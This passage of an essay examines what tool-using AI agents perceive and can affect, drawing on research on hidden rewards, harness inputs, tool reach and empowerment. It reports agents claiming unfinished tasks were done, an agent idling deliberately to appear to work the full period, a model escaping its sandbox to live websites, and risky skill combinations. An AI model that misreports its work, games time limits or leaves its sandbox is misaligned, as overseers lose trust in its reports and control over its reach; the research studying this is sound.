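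| State | Existing tests | Fault | Database | Class with existing tests only | Class with a new test added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | repaired | live | A | A1 |
| 2 | pass | repaired | copy | A | A1 |
| 3 | pass | unrepaired | live | A | A2 |
| 4 | pass | unrepaired | copy | A | A2 |
| 5 | fail | repaired | live | B | B1 |
| 6 | fail | repaired | copy | B | B1 |
| 7 | fail | unrepaired | live | B | B2 |
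| 8 | fail | unrepaired | copy | B | B2 |

An agent that can only run the existing tests can sort the eight states into two classes of four. If somebody adds a test that exercises the fault, the agent can sort them into four classes of two. A query that identifies the database splits each of these in half, so every state has its own class. The number of distinctions rises from 4 to 16 to 256.

The definition covers every sequence of actions, so an agent that can write and run its own tests already has the four classes before it writes any. The classes describe what the agent could find out, even if it is careless and never tries.

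### Checking a goal against the classes

The table also provides a test of whether a goal can be expressed in the agent's distinctions. A goal passes if no class contains both a state in which the goal is met and a state in which it is not.

"The existing tests pass" is met in states 1 to 4, which are exactly class A, so the goal passes. "The fault is repaired" is met in states 1, 2, 5 and 6, which make up only part of A and part of B, so it fails. Suppose developers compute a reward from what this agent observes. States 1 and 3 give the same observations, so they get the same reward under any formula, although the fault is repaired only in state 1. A reward can depend on whether the tests pass, which is a cue to a repair, but no reward computed from those observations can track the repair itself. Once there is a test for the fault, "repaired" is A1 and B1 combined, and a reward can track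 it. "Repaired, and connected only to the copy" would still fail until the agent could also query the database.

This consequence for goals is an inference from the definition. Ay and Löhr do not discuss rewards.

A more intelligent model would face the same limit. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study how far a developer can simplify a simulated world before the agent in it could tell the difference. The title refers to the thought experiment of a brain in a vat, which receives signals from a computer and cannot tell that it has no body. They argue that a simulation need only reproduce the actions available to the agent, the outcomes it can receive, and the statistical relation between the two.

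Rosas and colleagues group histories, whereas Ay and Löhr group states. Two histories belong to the same group if they support the same predictions for every future sequence of actions. Rosas and colleagues prove that these groups are the smallest world model that uses only past information, and that predictive beliefs about the hidden state reduce to the same groups whichever world model they started from. A stronger programming agent might think of writing a new test sooner, but if it can only run the old ones, it has the same two classes as a weak agent.

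The limit applies to rewards computed from what the agent observes. A programmer who can see whether the fault is gone could supply the reward instead. But Rosas and colleagues allow the reward to be part of what the agent receives, so the programmer's reward would count as another sensor. If that reward depends on whether the fault is gone, it would split the agent's classes much as the new test does. This works only if the evaluator can tell the states apart, and evaluators sometimes see less than the agent does.

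### Aiming at an outcome that stays hidden

People often pursue outcomes they will never see, and this is not irrational. The essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa, though she will probably never see the result. It seems an AI agent could do the same if it had a good enough model of the world.

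An agent can pursue a goal even if it cannot observe whether it has achieved it. Suppose a programming agent can either correct the cause of a fault or write a quick workaround, and the existing tests will pass in both cases. From what it has read about programming, it estimates that correcting the cause works nine times in ten and the workaround three times in ten. If told to repair the fault, the agent will correct the cause, although it never learns whether it succeeded. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) notes in formal terms that an agent can achieve a goal without realising it if the goal refers to real states while the agent acts on observations.

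*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* shows that replacing a hidden reward with its expected value, given everything the agent has observed, does not change the expected total that any policy earns. However, the agent may be unable to learn which actions earn the reward. The essay describes a problem in which the first of two actions earns the reward under one hypothesis, and the second earns it under the other. The observations are always the same, so no amount of experience favours either hypothesis.

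Suppose the programming agent's estimates are backwards, because in this unusual program the workaround succeeds nine times in ten and the correction only three. After a hundred jobs the agent has repaired about 30 faults, while an agent that knew the true rates would have repaired about 90. The tests passed every time, so the agent has not revised its estimates, and this shortfall, which theorists call regret, grows with every job. A reward for passing tests would not help either, since both methods would earn the same reward.

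The conclusion about goals should therefore be narrower. A person can tell an agent to repair a fault it cannot detect, and the agent may do it well if its beliefs are sound. But the agent's observations cannot show whether the repair worked, so they cannot be used to reward it or to correct the beliefs the agent acted on.

One response is to assume the worst. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that sometimes cannot see their reward, for instance because the human supervisor who gives it has gone home. The task has not changed, since the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. But if an agent can never observe the reward for an action, it cannot learn whether to seek or avoid that action. Their agent considers every problem that would look the same to it and chooses the best policy for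 the worst of them.

In their illustration, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees which. After enough attempts, it rules out going left, even if the treasure is there. This caution works when the agent can see the results of an alternative. It doesn't help the programming agent, which can't see the results of either method and faces the same worst case with both. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes an extreme form of the problem, called "hopeless", in which every policy is the best one for some reward function that the agent cannot rule out.

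Making the outcome visible is better, and it doesn't have to stay visible. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can press a button to see its rewards, for a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the rightmost cell without pressing the button and collect a reward it can't see, but the agent has to press the button first to learn this. Similarly, developers might need the new test only while they train an agent or check its work.

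*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* builds the requirement into the reward. It proposes assigning rewards only to states that differ in their observable consequences, and proves that for any reward of this kind there is an experiment that estimates it correctly on average. Running the experiment can ruin what the agent has made. In one example, an agent whose goal is to make paperclips works levers on a closed box that holds scrap metal and mechanical arms. Opening a shutter lets the agent see the metal, but also makes the arms move wildly and ruin whatever they have made. The agent can look now and then to learn what the levers do, but to keep any paperclips it must leave the shutter closed most of the time.

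### Effects the agent never senses

Ay and Löhr gave the blind actor no Umwelt, however much it changes its world. Similarly, an agent's Umwelt omits any effect that never returns to its sensors. Suppose one of the programming agent's commands also emails every customer, and nothing the agent later receives depends on whether the emails went out. There are now sixteen states, because each of the original eight can occur with or without the emails. An agent that otherwise only runs the existing tests still has two classes. An agent that has deleted a file can discover the loss by trying to open it, but this agent has no way to discover that the emails went out.

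An agent also can't perceive effects that occur after it has stopped. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers a bodyguard robot that could save a person by blocking bullets with its body. If the robot then receives the same "dead" observation forever, a reward based on observable consequences has to be the same whether or not the person survives. A software agent is in a similar position if it schedules a deletion for the night and its session ends in the afternoon.

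This can also mislead people who test agents. Rosas and colleagues want to use simplified worlds as sandboxes. Merging all equivalent states in a sandbox would not change the agent's behaviour, but testers could not check whether the customers had received any emails, because the sandbox would no longer contain that information.

A map for setting goals therefore has to list effects separately, from the point of view of the people they reach. This too is an inference, and it restores the effector world that von Uexküll included in the Umwelt. Ay and Löhr found no natural way to define the effector world on its own as a set of distinctions. Anyone can trace a sensor reading back to the states that would produce it, but tracing an action forward to the differences it makes in the world takes further assumptions.

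Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, offers a way to describe effects that doesn't depend on the agent's sensors. Draw a table with a row for each option open to the agent and a column for each thing its environment might do, and write the resulting world in each cell. The agent can ensure an outcome if some row contains only worlds with that outcome:

Ensure = {S : there is an option a such that, for every e, the world a·e is in S}

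Here S is a set of worlds, e is something the environment might do, and a·e is the world that results from a and e. The agent can prevent an outcome if some row contains no world with that outcome. It controls an outcome if it can both ensure and prevent it.

Suppose now that the existing tests do write to the database, and overwrite customer records if it is the live one:

| | Live database | Copy |
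|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | records overwritten | records safe |
| Don't run them | records safe | records safe |

The agent can prevent the loss of the records by not running the tests. It cannot ensure the loss, because the database might be a copy, so by Garrabrant's definition it does not control whether the records survive. A list of what the agent can ensure or control would therefore leave out the accident that the goal's author needs to know about. The author should first list every outcome that some action could cause in some circumstances, then use measures of influence to grade how much the agent affects each one.

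Someone also has to think of the states to include. The original table of eight states left out emails and customer records, and no calculation from it could have revealed that they were missing.

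## What do tool-using AI agents perceive?

The programming agent in the repair example had one sensor, a set of tests that passed or failed. Real agents receive far more, but all of it is text or images that a harness has put into the prompt. The designers of *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model that simulates agents' surroundings, had to write down what an agent does in seven kinds of environment and what comes back:

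| Environment | What the agent does | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Connected services | calls a tool | the tool's response, such as a file or a database record |
| Web search | sends a query or extracts a page | the results |
| Software project | reads and edits files, runs commands | file contents, changes and command output |
| Terminal | types commands | printed output |
| Android phone | touches, swipes, types | a description of the screen's elements and the app's state |
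| Website | clicks, types, navigates | an accessibility tree and the browser's state |
| Desktop computer | uses mouse and keyboard | an accessibility tree and the state of the windows |

An accessibility tree is a structured description of a screen's contents, such as buttons, headings and text boxes. Software provides it mainly for screen readers, which read the screen aloud to blind people. Qwen-AgentWorld handles only text, so it represents every screen as an accessibility tree. Many other agents receive screenshots, alone or with the tree.

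### Instructions and tool results

An agent's instructions are part of what it perceives, and they leave out whatever their author took for granted. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks a shopping agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The cart already holds three other items from earlier browsing, so an agent that simply places the order will buy those too. The instructions don't mention these items, but the agent could find them by looking in the cart.

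Before text reaches the model, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token to a number. The model doesn't receive the letters separately, so it must have learned how each token is spelled. This is one reason language models have miscounted the letters in ordinary words. An agent with a command line can avoid the problem by running a short program to count the letters.

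Tool results can lose much more. A harness may shorten a long result to save space, and if it keeps only the beginning and end of a log, an error message in the middle never reaches the model. Tools that fetch web pages often reduce them to clean text. According to *Web$hell* (2026), a proposal for a single interface to the web, this suits an agent gathering information from many pages, but it can remove the details needed to operate buttons and input fields. Full browser output keeps those details but makes prompts long and noisy.

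Some actions succeed without producing an informative result, as with the file deletion in Long and colleagues' example, so the agent has to look again to learn what happened. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) checked agents' reports on 152 web tasks against logs of every event on the pages. One combination of model and harness reported that it had finished every task, but according to the log it had finished only 59 per cent. The agent may have failed to look, misread the page or seen a page that gave no sign of the failure, and the result does not show which. In any of these cases, "stop when the form has gone through" would be a risky goal for that agent, because it often stops when the form has not gone through.

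### Screenshots and page descriptions

A screenshot shows layout and colour, but only for the part of a page that is in view. In the screenshot-only setting of *DSAgentBench* (2026), a test of data-science agents, the agent receives only one screenshot of the desktop at each step. It must reply with mouse and keyboard actions, or declare that it is waiting, has failed or is done.

Small print may become illegible if the harness or the model's provider shrinks the screenshot. A screenshot also doesn't show how a control works. *Tactile* (2026), which describes an interface for computer-using agents, points out that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without showing whether it belongs to an enabled button or which control will receive the next keystroke.

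An accessibility tree can supply much of this. It labels controls by type and may include elements further down the page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how websites can recognise agents, notes that structured page descriptions can also expose hidden or off-screen content that human visitors don't see. But the tree omits much of a page's appearance, so agents that rely on text are brittle when an instruction identifies its target by appearance, as *Probe to Act* (2026) observes, or when the target is missing from the page description.

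The tree also depends on developers labelling the elements on a screen. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined collections of screens used to train computer-using agents. In the newer collection, about 43 per cent of the elements counted as needing a description had none, and the figure for input controls was 73 per cent. The true gap is somewhat smaller, because the count includes some decorative images that need no description. Even so, an agent that relies on the tree may find several text boxes on the same form with no labels to tell them apart.

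Pop-up windows cause a different problem. *A11y-Compressor* (2026), a method for shortening accessibility trees, starts from trees flattened into plain lists. Such a list does not mark which buttons belong to a pop-up and which to the page behind it, though a person looking at the screen would see this at once. An agent may therefore keep trying to press a button that the pop-up is blocking.

*HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare administration, found that they generally did better with the accessibility tree than with screenshots alone. *EntWorld* (2026), which tests them on business software, found that they did best with both. The tree alone beat screenshots alone overall, but it was especially inadequate for old applications whose developers had filled it in badly or not at all.

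The input channel that works best in a test may be unavailable where people use the agent. HealthAdminBench warns that real deployments often lack structured descriptions, and *OS-Omni* (2026), a test that spans several operating systems, uses screenshots for its main experiments because every platform can provide them. A list of what an agent perceives therefore holds only for a particular harness and kind of software. A list made with structured descriptions turned on will include distinctions that a screenshot-only agent can't make.

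### When more detail helps

Early experience suggested that agents can do better with less information. A 2024 study of SWE-agent, a system that lets a language model search, view and edit code, varied the interface while keeping the model the same. The agent fixed more bugs when its file viewer showed a limited stretch of a file than when it showed the whole file. Designers of web agents also cut down what their models received, because the HTML code that defines a web page can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, most of them irrelevant to the task.

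In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) asked whether this still makes sense with better models. They used 330 office tasks, such as ordering items and filtering lists, on one company's business platform. Each agent received the accessibility tree, the tree with a screenshot, or the HTML, which in this experiment also included layout information. The table gives task completion rates for some of the models.

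| Model | Tree | Tree and screenshot | HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 55.8 | 59.7 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.1, less reasoning | 49.1 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.0 | 44.8 | 39.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, more reasoning | 46.4 | no image input | 27.6 |

The HTML was about eight times as long as the tree. The stronger models did better with the HTML, while most of the weaker ones did worse. The gains came from particular kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by 14.6 points, 11.8 of them from filtering lists, and several models got worse at filling in forms.

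To find out why, Enomoto and colleagues sorted the actions the browser had rejected. With HTML, agents less often clicked on buttons covered by other elements. The HTML included the stacking order of overlapping elements, and the researchers suspect the stronger models used it. But gpt-oss-20b more often tried to use elements that did not exist.

The stacking order of page elements shows whether a button is free or covered. When it was added to the prompt, only some models could use it, and the extra text caused others to miss distinctions they had been making.

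### What models see in a picture

Current models turn an image into a fixed sequence of tokens. They can attend to different tokens as they reason, but this does not add visual detail, as moving the eyes does for a person. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models nevertheless return to an image to check details. Its tasks include counting the separate fields in an aerial photograph, following a tangled rope from end to end, and finding every patch of cloth that matches a given outline.

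A program generated the exact geometry of each picture, so the right answer was known. An image generator then made the picture look like a photograph. The shapes and positions were too irregular to capture in a short description in words, so a model could not summarise the picture once and answer from the summary.

The test had 17 kinds of task with five pictures each. GPT-5.5 did best of the six models, with 9 correct answers out of 85 (10.6 per cent), and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds. Claude Fable 5 got 3.5 per cent. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent, so the generated pictures were readable. When models could write and run their own image-processing programs, they scored 24.7 to 50.6 per cent, but the programs were unreliable on realistic pictures and the models often failed to notice.

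The experiment did not include newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show what the best models can do now. It also used tasks chosen to be hard to do at a glance, whereas most office screens consist of text and standard buttons. The results are still a good reason to test an agent before asking it to "check that the cables match the wiring diagram", even if it reads documents perfectly.

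A model can represent an image accurately and still answer a question about it incorrectly. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a small model built to study counting. The researchers trained it to count up to 99 characters in text, but only up to 49 stones in pictures of Go boards. It counted perfectly within those ranges, but its accuracy fell to almost zero on boards with more than 49 stones. Its internal representation of those boards was still sound, but it failed to turn that representation into a number.

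### What stays in the prompt

A model keeps no record between calls, so an agent remembers only what the harness puts back into the prompt. Some harnesses put back very little. The agent in *WARC-Bench* (2025), a test on archived web pages, sees the current screenshot and at most five steps of history. It loses anything it read earlier unless it has repeated the information since.

In Enomoto and colleagues' experiments, agents usually did better when they could see earlier pages as well as the current one. Adding the four previous steps raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 28.5 to 39.4 per cent on a small reasoning budget, but GPT-5.1's only from 55.8 to 58.8. The researchers also tried showing agents only what had changed since the previous step. With nine steps of changes, GPT-5.1 scored the same as with nine full pages and used about a third of the tokens.

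When a long job fills the prompt, a harness may replace the older part with a summary. The summary reflects what seemed important when it was written, so it may leave out a detail that only matters later. Some agents keep files of notes from one session to the next, which can also leave out such details and can go out of date. Suppose the office agent notes that a colleague has finished with last year's budget. A month later she has reopened the accounts but the note hasn't changed, and the agent has no reason to doubt it unless the note is dated.

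### Elapsed time

A date is useful to an agent only if it also knows today's date. Language models have no internal clock, and a prompt looks the same whether the last message arrived a minute ago or a week ago. The agent has to infer the time from timestamps or look it up with a tool.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how much three agents relied on such cues when estimating how long their just-finished runs had taken. With complete records, including timestamps and the durations of tool calls, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. Removing the cues and the model's recorded reasoning raised that factor to 5.38 for Sol and to about 2.6 for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short exam questions, and without those questions the three agents were off by factors of 1.4 to 2.0. A tool that reported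 the elapsed time made the estimates almost exact.

Even with a clock available, an agent may not look at it in time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told the agents to work on tasks for set periods, from just over a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of its runs, Sol in 39 per cent and Fable in only 4 per cent. Asked in one case to work for 75 seconds, Fable reasoned for ten minutes before it first looked at the time, supposedly to keep to the requested period, and took a quarter of an hour to answer.

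The difference between the agents was mostly due to the models, since most of it remained when the researchers swapped Astra's and Fable's harnesses. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose records the researchers could classify, Astra appeared to finish early and then deliberately slept until the time was up. Astra can therefore track time well when told to work for an hour, but it may not work for the whole hour.

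Information an agent has looked up can also go stale. A stock price may be out of date after a few minutes, while a published regulation will probably be unchanged. For *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote conversations in which a user asks about something the agent has already looked up. They varied how much time passed before the last question and asked people whether the agent should look again or answer directly. They kept the 3,016 cases where the answer was clear and tested 18 models on them.

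The score averages how often a model looks again when it should and how often it refrains when it should, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The best model scored just above 55 per cent without timestamps, and no model scored above 65 per cent with them. Timestamps mostly made models look again more often, both when they should and when they shouldn't. Models also looked again more often in longer conversations, as if they were using the number of messages to estimate how much time had passed.

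Time seldom came up in the Qwen3 models' step-by-step reasoning, and the timestamps themselves appeared in fewer than 4 per cent of cases. Further training on examples of the right choice helped small models a great deal, so the weakness is not permanent, and all the models here are older than those in AgentTime. Still, given this result, we cannot assume that an agent will take account of the time once a harness prints it. Telling agents the time does have some effect. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiations ended differently when agents received the remaining time at every turn.

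### Why agents miss facts they could have known

An agent may act on a false picture because it never received the relevant fact, because it received the fact but didn't use it, or because it filled the gap with what its training made likely. In the ACCORD study, Jiang and colleagues examined failed runs for each of these causes.

Claude Opus 4.6 read the records of 30 failed runs by an agent based on GPT-5-mini and chose the main cause of each failure. The runs took place in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps with made-up personal data. In 11 runs, the agent lacked information it needed when it acted. In 10, the information was already in the prompt, but the agent's action contradicted it. The remaining 9 failed for other reasons, such as faulty reasoning or a misread instruction.

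Among the 11 runs, agents repeatedly found the right note or document but, instead of reading it, wrote a program that assumed its format. They also repeatedly failed to look beyond the tools they already knew. One agent, asked to delete a payment card from the user's apps, removed it from a single app and assumed that no other app had stored it, without checking what the other apps' tools could do.

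The total of 11 combines runs where the agent did not look with runs where it guessed something specific, such as using "card_id" for a field that is really called "payment_card_id". The two deserve separate treatment when someone is setting the agent's goal, because an agent that has not looked may still ask, while one that has guessed proceeds as if it had looked. The guess will be right in most apps, which makes it the same kind of cue as the tick's warm liquid.

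Jiang and colleagues also examined 30 failures in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and classified 20 as overlooked information and 8 as missing information. These figures are less convincing because a script classified the failures by fixed rules. For example, it counted a run as overlooked information if the agent picked up an object but never heated it as instructed, which could just as well be a failure of planning.

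Under Ay and Löhr's definition, an unread note is still part of the agent's world because the agent could open it. A colleague's unspoken need for a file is not part of that world if the agent has no way to ask. Making the agent read may be enough to fix the problem of the note, but somebody has to add a tool or change the goal to address the unspoken need.

Jiang and colleagues tried to achieve this by adding another agent that reviews any action that would change something before it is carried out. This agent searches the record for relevant facts, runs further read-only checks, and then approves the action or sends it back with the evidence. On AppWorld's harder tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 42.0 to 62.6 per cent, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 73.4 to 84.2 per cent. Asking GPT-5-mini to criticise its own proposed actions without new evidence slightly lowered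 its score.

The timing of the checks mattered. GPT-5-mini's baseline score on the standard tasks was 63.7 per cent. It scored 61.9 when prompted to survey the environment at the outset, 69.6 when prompted to inspect actual contents instead of guessing, and 78.0 with the full method. An early survey can't cover every fact that a later action will need, and the agent may have found the facts it does cover many steps earlier. This suggests that mapping an agent's surroundings once may not be enough, although in this experiment the agent did the survey, not its designers.

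### Recognising the need for a tool

To close a gap, an agent has to realise that it needs to look something up and then do it. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, measured these two abilities separately in 18 models. Of their 1,076 tasks, some required outside information such as live data, some required none, such as translation, and the rest mixed the two. The researchers first asked each model to list the tools a task needed without using them, then had it do the task and recorded which tools it called. Both times, they scored the model by dividing the number of tools in both its set and the correct set by the number in either.

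On tasks that required tools, GPT-5 scored 97 per cent for its list and 81 for its calls. On tasks that required none, it scored 94 and 59, and on mixed tasks 86 and 37. A model can score poorly for its calls and still give correct final answers. Qwen3-max passed 96 per cent of the tasks that needed no tools, but scored 19 per cent for its calls because it kept using tools. Unnecessary calls mostly waste time. Leaving out a necessary call is worse, because the model then answers from memory as if it had checked.

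However, whether a tool is necessary depends partly on the model, and these tasks had the same correct answer for every model. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) determined necessity separately for each of four small open models. Each model attempted every question ten times without help, and the researchers counted a tool as necessary for that model if any attempt was wrong. They then offered the models a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions.

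The models either used a tool they didn't need or failed to use one they needed in 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 per cent of the factual questions. Llama-3.2-3B failed to use a calculator it needed in 39 per cent of the arithmetic problems, while Qwen3-8B used one it didn't need in 38 per cent. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether it needed a tool. In most of the errors, the model used a tool when this activity indicated no need for one, or didn't use one when the activity indicated a need.

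A classifier can detect information that the model itself doesn't use, and these models are much smaller than those behind today's leading agents. But GPT-5's lists also differed from its calls. Asking an agent which facts it would need to check is therefore a poor way to find out which it will check. Finding out requires giving the agent a task in which a fact matters and observing whether it checks that fact.

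## What can these agents affect, including what nobody listed?

Designers usually start from a list of tools. The office agent's tools for handling files in the shared folder make up its listed action space. Its effective action space is everything it can bring about, which may be smaller or larger. A mail tool without a valid password is on the list but can't send anything. But if the folder synchronises with colleagues' laptops, deleting a file also removes their copies, which the person who listed "delete files" may not have considered.

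### A few tools and what they reach

Suppose the office also gives the agent a command line. The list grows by one entry, but the agent can now run any program on the computer. It can change the settings of other software, or write a script that deletes files at midnight. With a browser, it can also visit any public website and, if it has someone's password for a site, do whatever that person can do there.

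General tools like these are spreading. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into those that read data (perception), analyse it (reasoning) or change something outside the agent (action). Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures don't show how often agents called the tools.

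The names of an agent's tools are a poor guide to what it can affect. Stein treats the tools as defining the agent's action space, but in one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if it has the login details, or by running code if it has an access token, a string that works like a password. Removing the Drive tool closes only one of these routes, so passwords and tokens also belong on the map, including any the agent could find in a file.

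The files an agent stores can have effects after its session ends, for instance when it saves instructions that another agent later reads and follows. An agent can also act through people. If it has no delete tool, it can write to a colleague that nobody needs the old folder any more, and the colleague may delete it.

The list can also change while the agent is working. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language model can often use a new tool as soon as its description is in the prompt. The paper compares nine protocols that connect agents with tools or with one another, two of which let the participants agree on message formats during the exchange. AI agents also help write the tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6 per cent of new tool servers in January 2025 and in 62 per cent by February 2026.

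### When two harmless tools meet

Checking each tool separately misses what several can do together. If one add-on lets an agent read files and another lets it send data, the agent could leak a document, even though neither add-on alone would make that possible.

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for such pairs among skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts for agents. They collected 1,520 skills from a public registry and listed ten combinations of abilities that a cautious policy would forbid, such as both reading files and sending data. When checked individually, 651 of the skills passed. A scanner flagged 22 per cent of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills.

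The scanner matched patterns in text and raised many false alarms. A person checked a sample of 200 matches, with two language models giving a first opinion, and the results implied that about 18 per cent of all matches were real risks. With a further assumption about pairs that match several patterns, that comes to roughly 8,600 risky pairs, or 4 per cent of all pairs. Wang and colleagues checked only pairs, and checking every group of three would have meant nearly 46 million combinations.

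*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents together can reach an outcome that neither can reach alone. This happens when the outcome requires two abilities at once and each agent has only one of them. A diagram with arrows from single abilities to outcomes cannot represent this, because neither ability leads to the outcome by itself.

An agent may not use a combination of skills that it has. Wang and colleagues directly asked three of Anthropic's models to download a program and run it, which some of the flagged pairs made possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 did both in 36 of 39 trials and only downloaded the program in the other three. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control that kept the request but varied the skills, compliance was highest with no skills installed, at 17 of 18 trials. The models could already run commands, so they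 apparently didn't need the skills for this request. An office that carefully vets its agent's skills may gain little if the agent also has a command line.

### Measuring reach in bits

Counting tools is a poor measure of an agent's reach, since a command line and a tool that only renames files would each count as one. Counting actions is not much better, because many actions have the same result. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed treating the agent's surroundings as a communication channel. The agent sends signals by acting and receives them through its own sensors at a later time. Its empowerment is the greatest amount of information it could pass to itself in this way:

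Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the action, or a sequence of actions, and S is the agent's sensor reading afterwards. The mutual information I(A; S) is the average number of bits the reading provides about which action the agent took. It depends on p(a), how often the agent chooses each action, and the formula uses the p(a) that maximizes it.

Suppose the office agent can do four things with an old budget file: leave it, rename it, move it to archive A or move it to archive B. Archive A keeps files permanently, and archive B erases them after thirty days.

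| Action | What the agent sees if it can list the archives | What it sees if it can list only the folder | What a colleague finds after two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the file | file in place | file in place | file in place |
| Rename it | file with a new name | file with a new name | file with a new name |
| Move it to A | file in A | file gone | file in A |
| Move it to B | file in B | file gone | file erased |

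If the agent can list the archives, it can tell all four results apart. Choosing each action a quarter of the time makes the four readings equally likely, and its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If it can list only the folder, the two archives look alike, so three readings remain and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. It reaches that value by using each archive one time in six and each of the other two actions one time in three, which makes the three readings equally likely. Using all four actions equally often would give only 1.5 bits.

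Taking the maximum matters more when many actions are duplicates. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which do the same thing. If the agent used all 100 equally often, its readings would carry less than a tenth of a bit about its actions. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it can choose between two different effects.

The agent that cannot list the archives has lost 0.42 bits because it sees less of its effect on the office, but it can still affect the office as much as before, including by destroying the budget. Klyubin and colleagues accepted this because they wanted a measure that an agent could calculate from its own sensors and actions. They define what an agent does solely by what it perceives. They give the example of a neurosurgeon, who may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the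 patient never perceives the result, even indirectly, they will never know they have this control.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as a measure of both an agent's control and its ability to sense that control. A low value could therefore mean that an agent can do little, or that it can do a great deal without noticing, like the programming agent that unknowingly emailed every customer. The measure also doesn't reflect how much each result matters, since renaming a file and erasing it each count as one result.

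The effect can be measured somewhere other than the agent's sensor. Klyubin and colleagues allow anything that happens after the action to replace the sensor reading in their formula, though their own examples are a series of readings and the agent's memory. If the channel ends with what a colleague finds after two months, the four actions have four different results again and the value returns to 2 bits. Using the formula this way is an inference from their work, and it requires somebody to have thought of the colleague.

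### Empowerment in language-model agents

Researchers had calculated empowerment mainly for small simulated worlds, where they could count every state. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) developed a way to estimate it from the text that agents read and write. They trained a neural network to judge how well an agent's present observation predicts a later one, first without knowing the agent's action and then with it. The improvement in prediction estimates how much the action mattered.

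Their version differs from the original in two ways. It uses the actions the agent actually chooses rather than the best possible mix of actions, so it leaves out an agent's power to erase a database if the agent never did so in the trials. It also refers to the true state of the environment, which would include effects the agent cannot see, but the estimate relies on the agent's observations and so misses those effects.

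In two simple games with known answers, the estimates closely followed the true values. Song and colleagues then tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena's working websites. On three of the four kinds of site, the models with higher empowerment also earned higher task rewards, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. This is weak support because it comes from only four models. The shopping site showed no clear relation, perhaps because the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices. Pooling the results from all the sites reduced the correlation to 0.39.

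We learn more about effective action spaces from the exceptions. The model Qwen2.5-32B did badly on tasks in a copy of Reddit, yet its estimated empowerment was about as high as that of stronger models. In 40 per cent of its runs, it had left the copy and gone to real websites, including the actual Reddit. The researchers had meant the agent to work inside a sandbox, but its browser could reach the live web, and this raised the estimate.

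Song and colleagues also changed a shop's administration site so that agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o, with memory of one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones, where the negative value is a product of the approximation. The estimate rose when the agent gained access to more of the site, although nobody had set up the estimator to detect logins.

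This could make empowerment useful as an alarm, but false alarms are likely. All the models did badly in simulated customer service for a retailer, but the smaller ones scored higher on empowerment because they made up invalid tool calls, which returned varied error messages. Song and colleagues also point out that the measure misses indirect influence over what other agents believe and decide, so an agent that persuades a colleague to delete a folder might not set off the alarm.

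### A circuit that became a radio

Measuring empowerment, like listing tools, depends on somebody knowing where to look. An experiment with ten transistors shows how a device can come to depend on part of its surroundings that its makers had not considered. Paul Layzell wanted to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. He connected the transistors through a board of programmable switches and used an evolutionary algorithm to try different connections. The algorithm kept the circuits that scored best, then altered and recombined them.

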